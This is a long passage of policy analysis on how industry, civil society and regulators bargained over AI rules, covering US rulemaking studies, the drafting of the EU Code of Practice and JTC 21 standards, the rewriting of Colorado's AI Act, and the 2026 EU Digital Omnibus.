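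More recent work suggests that comments have less influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises a study by Alexander Love (2026) of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to protect themselves in court while keeping the policy they prefer. Steven Balla and colleagues (2022) found that mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. Other computational studies of large numbers of comments find at best a weak link between what people ask for and what the final rules contain.

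These results can be true together. Suppose an agency's final audit rule cites 90 comments, 60 from businesses and 30 from everyone else, and a third of the citations in each group lead to a change. Two-thirds of the citations change nothing, as in Love's study, but businesses get 20 of the 30 changes because the agency cited more of their comments. If their changes also affect more important clauses, the rule as a whole will move towards what businesses want.

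Which rules a study examines also matters. The rules the Yackees studied drew about 50 comments each on average, so a few companies could supply much of what an agency read. A rule that attracts thousands of comments, press coverage and interest from Congress gives officials more reasons to resist any one group.

Part of the business advantage may also come from making smaller requests. A company may want a deadline moved by six months, which an agency can grant without giving up its policy. A mass campaign more often wants the agency to drop a rule or write a much stronger one, which would mean admitting that the proposal was a mistake.

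Most of these studies compare a proposal with the final rule, so they miss influence that came earlier. For example, a developer could persuade officials to leave a strict test out of the proposal, then submit a comment praising it. If the agency changes nothing, the comment appears to have had no effect, even though the developer got what it wanted.

### Who can use the procedure well

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Such comments take time and training to write. A developer's lawyer can name the clause she objects to, offer replacement wording and attach a cost estimate. Her comment will also be useful later if the company sues. A nurse who has seen an AI system miss a dangerous drug interaction may write a hundred words about it after a shift.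 Her comment might contain the more important fact, but agency staff will struggle to use it unless they can tell which part of the rule it affects.

Agencies are right to give more weight to evidence than to the number of comments on technical questions. This is harder to defend when the question is how much risk people should have to accept in return for cheaper or earlier products. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and the studies they cite cannot settle it. But individuals' comments are also a poor guide to public opinion, because they come from people who heard about the proposal and felt strongly enough to respond.

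Deadlines add to specialists' advantage. The July federal bill sets a 180-day deadline, so officials who allowed 60 days for comments would have about four months for everything else, including the draft, White House review and replies to objections. Officials on that schedule will welcome comments that include finished wording.

Aaronson and Moreno recommend wider publicity, clearer background material, regular online town halls and more outreach to underrepresented groups. These steps would bring in more people, but they would do little for the nurse if the agency still set her comment aside for being short and citing no sources. It would help her more if the agency assigned staff to contact people like her, check what happened, and write up the problem as an objection that it has to answer in the final rule.

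## Codes and technical standards drafted together with industry

A government can bring interest groups together to write a draft, instead of asking them to comment on its own. A nurses' union at such a meeting could refuse to agree until the others had dealt with its point about missed drug interactions. But seats are limited, and the groups that get them may compromise at the expense of those left out.

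### What happened when American agencies negotiated rules

The lawyer Philip Harter argued for negotiated rulemaking in *Negotiating Regulations* (1982). He thought ordinary rulemaking encouraged groups to exaggerate, because each was building a record for a later court case. In direct talks, a group could admit which points mattered most to it and give way on the others. A developer might accept yearly audits, for example, if auditors kept its test results confidential. Harter expected the resulting rules to be better, quicker to write and less likely to end up in court.

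He recommended negotiation only for some rules. He doubted it would work with many more than 15 participants or in disputes about fundamental values. He also thought every side needed enough power to stop the others from going ahead without it. An audit rule would meet some of these conditions, since the parties could trade the frequency of audits against their scope or secrecy. How much catastrophic risk people should have to accept is closer to a question of fundamental values.

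In the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, Congress set out a procedure for US agencies to draft rules with the groups they affect. The agency picks a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, and takes a seat on it. The committee seeks consensus, which means that every interest represented agrees, unless the members choose another definition. The agency may pay the expenses of members who could not otherwise afford to take part. It keeps the power to decide and must still publish the agreed text for comment.

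In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules with its other significant rules to see whether negotiation had saved time or prevented lawsuits. The negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with 3 years for the rest. Opponents sued over six of the twelve negotiated rules (50 per cent), compared with 26 per cent of significant rules in general. Negotiation had created new disputes, such as who deserved a seat and whether the agency had kept to the deal.

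Harter replied that Coglianese's average included rules the agency had delayed for other reasons, and that most of the lawsuits were minor or concerned points outside the agreement. With only twelve rules, the gap in lawsuits is about three cases, which is weak evidence that negotiation causes litigation but better evidence against the large savings Harter had promised.

Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein found a different benefit in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), which drew on interviews with about 150 people who had helped make eight negotiated and six conventional rules at the same agency. Those who had negotiated learned more and were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule. However, the agency had chosen which rules to negotiate, so it may have picked disputes that were easier to settle. The interviews also covered only participants, who might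 be very satisfied with a rule that shifted a cost onto people without a seat on the committee.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice resembles a negotiated rule, but no group had a formal veto over its wording. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organises the drafting. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drafting a code. Civil society organisations, academics and other companies may only "support the process".

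The Act leaves open who writes the text. The AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The work went through these steps:

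1. **September 2024.** The AI Office held an opening meeting. The Commission put the number of participants at about 1,000.
2. **November 2024.** The chairs published a first draft, and participants had two weeks to comment.
3. **December 2024.** A second draft appeared on 19 December, with comments due in mid-January.
4. **March 2025.** A third draft followed, and participants had less than three weeks to respond.
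5. **July 2025.** The chairs delivered the final code on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.
6. **August 2025.** The Commission and a board of member states judged the code adequate, and the first companies signed.

Companies that expected to sign had extra access to the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with the German organisation LobbyControl before the final text appeared, describes dedicated workshops where model providers met the chairs. Fifteen American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. By the campaigners' count, about 350 of the nearly 400 approved organisations had no access to these workshops. Their sources complained that the AI Office did not send the minutes to other participants, despite a commitment to do so.

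Most participants attended large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not speak or type comments. The head of a European writers' organisation asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up later to find allies. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

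Google, by contrast, objected in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, but they needed fewer allies because they could spend an hour explaining a problem to a chair, while a charity had to win an online vote to get its question read out.

The Corporate Europe Observatory report was published before the Commission had answered the campaigners' questions. When the Commission announced the final code, it emphasised that independent experts had written it with input from about 1,000 participants. That is a fair answer to the claim that companies wrote the code, but it does not explain why only companies had regular meetings with the experts. A better defence is that the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain,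 told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise for this reason. The chairs also needed technical information that only providers had, but they could have got it in the same workshops and then published the minutes.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The French firm Wavestone led a group that included the consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Accenture, a partner of several large model providers, had bought Intellera. The think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

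According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of comments can influence what the drafters write. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the important questions were whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The campaigners could not establish either. Wavestone declined to say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy.

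### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had weakened the code. Its main evidence was how the code changed between its second and third drafts. The table also includes the final code, which the campaigners had not seen.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" is a systemic risk that signatories must assess | It moves to "other types of risk for potential consideration" | It is not among four risks that signatories must always assess, but they must consider risks to fundamental rights, with non-discrimination as an example |
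| Outside evaluation | Independent experts should assess the most capable models | Companies must obtain it before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Companies must obtain it unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator |
| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No equivalent measure |
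| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" | "Reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of such output | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the company's terms |

The campaigners were right that the third draft demoted discrimination. They also had lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for this change in identical wording. This evidence falls short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture. The papers show that industry pressed for the change, and the drafts show that the text changed as industry wanted, but neither shows that the chairs made the change because the companies asked for it.

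The chairs may have had a legal reason. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and the third draft repeated this test. Even a simple system can discriminate against job applicants, so a chair could reasonably doubt that discrimination belonged on the list. But the same definition also refers to harmful effects on fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, so the law allowed either choice.

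The final code partly reversed the change. Signatories must draw up a list of possible systemic risks and consider fundamental rights in doing so, but they still judge for themselves whether discrimination by their model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 had raised this problem about the third draft, which would have let providers decide which risks were foreseeable.

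The record on copyright is mixed. The third draft weakened the duty to check datasets obtained from others, and the final code dropped it, a clear gain for developers. The final code is stricter on infringing output than the third draft, because it requires companies to put safeguards in place rather than make reasonable efforts. A coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' organisations rejected the final code as inadequate, while Google complained that parts of it departed from EU copyright law.

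The final code still requires outside evaluation of many new models, which the AI Act itself does not. A source at an AI governance charity told the campaigners that industry had resisted this requirement, but far less than it had resisted the copyright measures. The exceptions leave companies some discretion, since a developer makes the first judgement about whether its new model is as safe as an older one. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the campaigners made. Developers won important changes in the third draft and kept some of them, but the chairs did not weaken the text at every stage.

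### The option not to sign

Developers could refuse to sign the code, so they did not need a formal veto over it. Google had cast doubt on whether it would sign, and Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the code changed significantly. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

A provider that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does, and the Commission has to assess its explanation. From August 2026, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How much a provider gains by not signing therefore depends on how hard it is to prove compliance alone.

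Suppose a company that does not sign the code spends €4 million a year explaining its own methods, and has a 20 per cent chance each year of a dispute with the Commission that would cost it €50 million. Not signing then costs it an average of €14 million a year, so the chairs cannot ask for more than €14 million worth of safety work a year if they want its signature. If stricter enforcement doubles the chance of a dispute, the limit rises to €24 million. Nash's bargaining example shows the same effect, with the larger share going to the side that has the better alternative.

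The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. That threat would have been stronger if companies had believed the Commission was willing to use it. In early 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, was promising that the code would create no "extra burden", and the American government was pressing the Commission to relax its rules. The Commission's political position probably made companies less afraid to refuse.

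More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, and objected in particular to the copyright rules.

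Meta's refusal to sign shows that at least one company's threat was real, and that the chairs did not concede everything needed to keep Meta. The other signatures show that most leading developers preferred the final text to the trouble of going without it, but not how much stricter the code could have been without losing them. Google signed after expressing doubts, but only Google knows whether it would also have signed the second draft. The signatures are also not evidence that the rules are fair, because the patients and artists affected by the code could not sign or refuse it.

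Mistakes in the code are also hard to correct once companies have signed it. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, but a member of the European Parliament noticed that the code seemed to excuse them from this in some cases. The member asked the Commission to correct the code. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot give them binding orders.

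Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code. She closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). This did not itself change the code. If the Commission is right that it cannot assess individual parts, a group that wins an exemption during drafting can keep it as long as the rest of the code is good enough.

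### Who writes European AI standards

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021. The Act might require "appropriate" human oversight, for instance, and the committee would then specify in a standard what a provider has to do to achieve it, which affects how much protection people get.

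National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, who usually work for companies, consultancies, universities or public authorities. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

Outsiders cannot easily tell which interests have a majority on the committee. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered a survey in spring 2025. The European Commission cites the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. In an earlier report, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members and counted more than half as working for companies or consultancies.

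The two counts may differ partly because of who replied. If 74 of the 146 respondents came from outside industry, they would be a bare majority of respondents. They would be only 38 per cent of the whole committee if all 49 non-respondents came from industry. The "independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients. A published list of members and their employers would settle most of the disagreement.

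The number of members would still be a poor measure of influence, because taking part requires money and time. Some national bodies charge experts a fee, and meetings continue for years. In December 2025 the committee circulated a revised draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Members had until 4 January to ask the drafters to reconsider, and the working group met on 7 and 9 January. A three-day workshop in Delft on bias and data quality also took place in early January. A company with several standards specialists can cover both the draft and the workshop, whereas a rights organisation with one expert may have to choose between them.

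The EU pays four organisations yearly grants to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards work. The grants cover work on standards of every kind, including those for AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
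| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These grants have given diffuse interests a real presence. Without the grants, consumers would face the free-rider problem that Olson described. However, only the national bodies, not the funded organisations, can vote on whether to adopt a standard.

Experts on the committee work by consensus. Standards bodies define this as the absence of sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned, so not everyone has to agree. A lone consumer expert can delay a clause by objecting, but the chair has to judge whether the objection is substantial and whether consumers are an important enough part of those interests. In practice the expert needs allies, who are easier to find when participants know whom everyone represents.

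National bodies sometimes stop a draft. The ETUC bulletin describes the case of a draft standard on quality management, which sets out how a provider should organise its compliance work. In the vote that closed at the end of January 2026, the draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represented. The consultation had produced 1,288 comments, and the drafters set aside five days in London in March to go through disputed ones. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that a revised version later became the first AI Act standard the Commission formally recognised. The procedure can therefore correct a text that many countries dislike, though the vote does not show whose comments prevailed.

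Pressure to finish the standards has narrowed the group drafting them. In October 2025, when the standards were badly late, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, a small group of already active experts would finish six delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to save time, but it gave more influence to people who could already afford to take part. Companies that dislike a duty may also have little to lose from delay, since the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems that the standards support.

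### The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the committee works. It wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes published, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the experts would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

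EU judges ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them, and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. In 2024 they held that the public interest in seeing finished standards can override those bodies' wish to sell them. They did not decide whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants.

The European Commission answered in February 2026 that a draft standard is not yet law, so the 2024 ruling does not cover it. It added that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also said it held no information on who employs the experts. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from disclosing one another's identity or affiliation.

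These answers make it hard for the Commission to show that it monitors the balance of interests, because it does not know whose employees are writing the standards. It can monitor the content more easily. Seven of its officials follow the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission also judged an existing international standard on AI management unsuitable, because the standard's concept of risk differed from the Act's. Companies that already followed that standard would presumably have preferred to keep it, so the Commission has not always accepted what was easiest for industry.

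The Commission rejected the suggestion to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, so the committee would lose people who know how the systems work. This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since a provider's engineer could still attend if the public knew where she worked.

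In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed reply but wrote that important issues remained, especially access to agendas, minutes and information about the committee's composition. She wanted her staff to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

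On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The campaigners had won support for their main complaint after 16 months. The request does not bind the Commission or the standards organisations, and it came too late for anyone to use better records while the quality management standard was still a draft.

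### Whether money, balance and published minutes help

The campaigners' proposals are plausible, and governments have tried versions of all of them. The evidence that they make committees fairer is incomplete.

Funding clearly increases attendance, but it cannot give an organisation a vote. The European Commission reports that its funding of the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023 and that they took part in more technical work. They still complained about the length and cost of the process and about weak participation at national level, where the votes are.

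Rules on balanced membership can fail for a similar reason. American standards organisations often limit how many committee seats any one interest may hold. Before the National Fire Protection Association's 1980 annual meeting, one of its panels had approved plastic conduit for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel conduit, who stood to lose sales, spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote at the meeting, where members rejected the plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A rival sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers immunity from antitrust law. The panel's balance had not protected its decision because the association's members held the final vote. In Europe, a balanced JTC 21 could face a similar problem if industry dominated the national bodies.

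Disclosure at least lets outsiders check for bias. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) used public records to study 221 meetings of committees that advise the American drug regulator. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. The researchers recalculated the votes without those people. The margins often became less favourable to the drug under discussion, but the majority did not change at any meeting. The conflicts mattered less than critics of industry might have feared. Outsiders could learn this only because members had to disclose their conflicts, and nobody can do the same calculation for the AI standards committee.

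Publishing everything people say in meetings can discourage them from disagreeing. In 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates learned that transcripts of its meetings existed and agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but newer members came better prepared, and on balance their contributions became more informative.

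Unlike central bankers, who all work for the same institution, experts on AI standards have different employers. An engineer might keep quiet about a fault in her employer's product if her remarks would be published under her name. The committee could avoid this by leaving individual remarks out of the minutes while publishing each expert's employer, the written proposals, and the reasons for rejecting comments. A consumer organisation could then see which clause changed after a developer's proposal and raise it with its national standards body before the vote.

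## Bargaining between AI developers and the businesses that use AI

Businesses that buy AI systems also have reason to read developers' proposals closely, because a duty that a developer avoids may fall on them. Many of these businesses, such as banks and hospital chains, are rich and well organised, so they might provide what Galbraith called countervailing power. But they might also make deals with developers at the expense of the people whose jobs, loans and treatment depend on AI decisions.

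### Who should test a hiring tool

Suppose a developer builds a hiring tool on its general-purpose model and sells it to 400 employers. Each year the tool wrongly rejects 2,000 qualified applicants, who each lose $3,000 in pay before they find other work. The developer could find and fix the fault by spending $1 million a year on tests. Employers could also catch the fault, but each would have to spend $10,000 a year testing its own use of the tool.

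| Who has to test | Cost to developer | Cost to employers | Loss to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Employers | 0 | $4 million | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | $6 million |

Employers will argue that the developer can test more cheaply, and the developer will reply that employers know their own vacancies best. Both save money if nobody tests, so they could settle the dispute by agreeing not to test. Employers have some interest in a better tool, since this one loses them good staff. But an employer with 200 applicants for one job may never notice that the tool rejected ten good ones.

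Some faults are visible to only one side. The developer can find out once, for every employer, whether its model marks down women's applications, but it may never know that one employer has set the hiring tool to reject anyone with a two-year career gap. A sensible rule would therefore divide the testing between developers and employers, which leaves them a lot to negotiate. Often a separate software firm builds the tool on another company's model, and that firm would also prefer someone else to do the testing.

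AI developers and the employers that use their hiring tools also argue about who compensates an applicant if a tool unlawfully discriminates against her. Suppose a court awards her $90,000 and finds the employer two-thirds at fault and the developer one-third, but the employer has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, she gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $90,000 from the developer, which would then have to recover what it could from the employer.

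### Colorado's 2024 Act and the failed talks

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required both the developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These systems help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The Act also required yearly impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on the broad understanding that the threat of these rules would force later improvements.

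Developers and deployers agreed on some of the changes they wanted. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) sets out the joint demands of the Colorado Technology Association, the technology trade group TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The groups wanted to replace consumers' right of appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general, end mandatory self-reporting, and add a right to cure, which lets a company correct a violation before it faces a penalty. These changes would have saved developers and deployers money without moving any duty from one to the other.

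It was harder to agree on who should prevent discrimination. A draft report from the Colorado AI Impact Task Force, a state body that looked for ways to revise the Act, recorded firm disagreement over the duty of care. A revision bill failed in spring 2025. David Stauss, a lawyer cited in Andrews's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (2025), thought it failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for how customers used a model after its release. McDermott Will & Emery's *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) adds complaints that the bill still covered too many decisions and required technically infeasible monitoring.

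Polis put the Act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO (a union federation) and two other organisations urged legislators not to delay or substantially change it. But more than 50 civil society organisations supported a replacement bill, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had written the original Act, sponsored the replacement.

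On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez thought he had a deal, but it collapsed on Monday. According to the Kiowa County Press, it would have simplified disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The Sum & Substance, a news site that the Colorado Chamber publishes, reported in *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* that a late amendment made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable.

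The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together, but "big tech" had refused because of the liability. He probably overstated how far deployers had agreed. The Chamber called the liability provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025), and organisations of school boards and school executives welcomed a delay because they could not afford to comply by February. Deployers also had reason to dislike joint liability, because a school district might have to pay for a bankrupt developer's fault. Legislators postponed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left the rest of its text unchanged.

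### The private agreement and the 2026 law

Polis then convened a smaller working group, which met in private from October 2025. Business and technology groups often opposed civil rights and labour groups, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). In March 2026 the group announced unanimous agreement, though Coltrain and Klamann found that nearly every member had asked for revisions when voting yes.

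The group settled the liability dispute by making each company liable for its share of the fault. A developer would owe nothing if a customer used its system in a way that the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for. Companies would no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination, but deployers would have to tell people when AI influenced a decision about them.

Rodriguez introduced a bill based on the agreement on 1 May. Nobody opposed it at its first hearing four days later, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists ten witnesses who asked for amendments. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) describes several of their requests.

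| Party | What it wanted in 2026 | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Less detail in explanations to consumers | The detail stays, but companies may withhold trade secrets |
| American Innovators Network, speaking for smaller developers | A right to cure that does not expire | The right expires in 2030 |
| Colorado Chamber | Liability by relative fault and no new private lawsuits | Both |
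| Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a working group member | No changes that would upset the compromise | The compromise, with a shorter cure period |
| Unions | No right to cure, and stronger protections to replace the lost risk assessments | 60 days to cure, and no risk assessments |
| Data & Society, a research institute | Yearly audits by developers and deployers | No audits |

The working group had proposed a 90-day cure period with no expiry date. Rodriguez insisted on the stricter version, which shows that a legislator could still change a settled bargain in consumers' favour.

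Consumer groups and unions got less than the 2024 Act had promised, partly because the Act was becoming a weaker fallback if talks failed. Legislators had already postponed it, and President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI rules. In April 2026 the developer xAI sued to overturn the Act, the Justice Department joined the suit, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. The lawsuit came after the March agreement, so it cannot explain the terms, but it left unions with an even weaker fallback when they asked for changes in May. Rodriguez also blamed technology companies' "massive amounts of money", according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). His remark is a participant's judgement and does not separate the effect of money from that of federal pressure.

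Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer that uses the hiring tool will have to:

1. tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
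2. explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone;
3. on request, explain how she can correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The tool's developer must tell the employer about its intended uses, known risks and limitations, and the kinds of data behind it. But the law does not require anyone to test the tool. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong date in her record but not the score the tool gave her. She can still sue under existing law if the tool discriminated unlawfully, but if it marked her down for an unusual page layout, she probably has only the explanation, the correction and perhaps the review.

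A company that supplies only the underlying model can fall outside the law if it has no actual knowledge that another firm has built the model into a hiring tool. This gives the supplier a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would extend duties to "midstream developers", according to Byte Back (2026), which might cover the firm that builds the hiring tool. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the office also asked how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on tools that outside vendors operate. Developers and deployers could continue their argument in written comments and at a hearing scheduled for 26 October (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

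The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act voids contract terms that would protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own unlawful discrimination. Without this clause, a powerful developer could use its sales contracts to shift its liability under the statute to small employers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the law's scope and liability provisions may lead companies to keep safeguards that it no longer requires.

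Enforcement looks limited, since only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Jed Brown, a computer scientist, told the committee that the office lacked the resources to handle the number of violations he expected, and asked for a private right to sue. The bill gives the office $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimated need for four-tenths of a full-time post.

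### How the EU divided the duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties among three kinds of company. In the hiring example, a developer that supplies only the general-purpose model must document it for firms that build on it. The software firm that turns the model into a hiring tool has the heaviest duties, because it provides a high-risk system. It must manage the risks, check the data and show that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The employer must follow the tool's instructions, inform applicants and have a competent person oversee the tool. An employer that adapts an ordinary chatbot to screen applicants can also become subject to the software firm's duties.

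The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so most of the compliance work would have fallen on the businesses using them, which suited developers. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes, according to a document that TIME published the following year. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the makers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, but the final Act kept binding duties. These duties benefit software firms and the applicants their software assesses, because the firms cannot check a model properly if its maker tells them nothing about it.

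### The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI before most of the high-risk duties took effect. Negotiators agreed on the amendment on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force in July. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes it as part of a wider drive for simplification in response to industry's demands.

Its main purpose was to delay duties on AI systems. Those for systems that affect fundamental rights, including hiring tools, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Companies had a good argument for more time, because the technical standards were late. But the delay harms job applicants. In the hiring example, 16 more months without tests would mean about 2,700 more wrongful rejections and $8 million in lost pay.

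The fiercest dispute was over AI in industrial products. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Industry wanted to take all twelve product sectors out of the Act's framework, arguing that existing product laws already covered them. The Parliament's majority supported this, as did the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who personally lobbied other governments and the Commission. Most member states resisted until France and Italy moved towards Germany's position.

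In the end, only machinery left the framework, which disappointed the companies that had wanted all twelve sectors out. The Commission must write suitable AI requirements into machinery law before August 2028, so people who work beside these machines should still get protection. In this dispute, industrial companies asked for less safety work under the AI Act rather than trying to make developers do more of it.

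Civil society groups also failed to block a provision in the amendment that lets developers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The groups objected that this would make the collection of such data more widespread. Legislators answered that preventing bias was also in the public interest. The applicant in the hiring example has an interest in keeping such data private but also in its use, because a company cannot check whether its tool rejects disabled people more often without knowing who is disabled.

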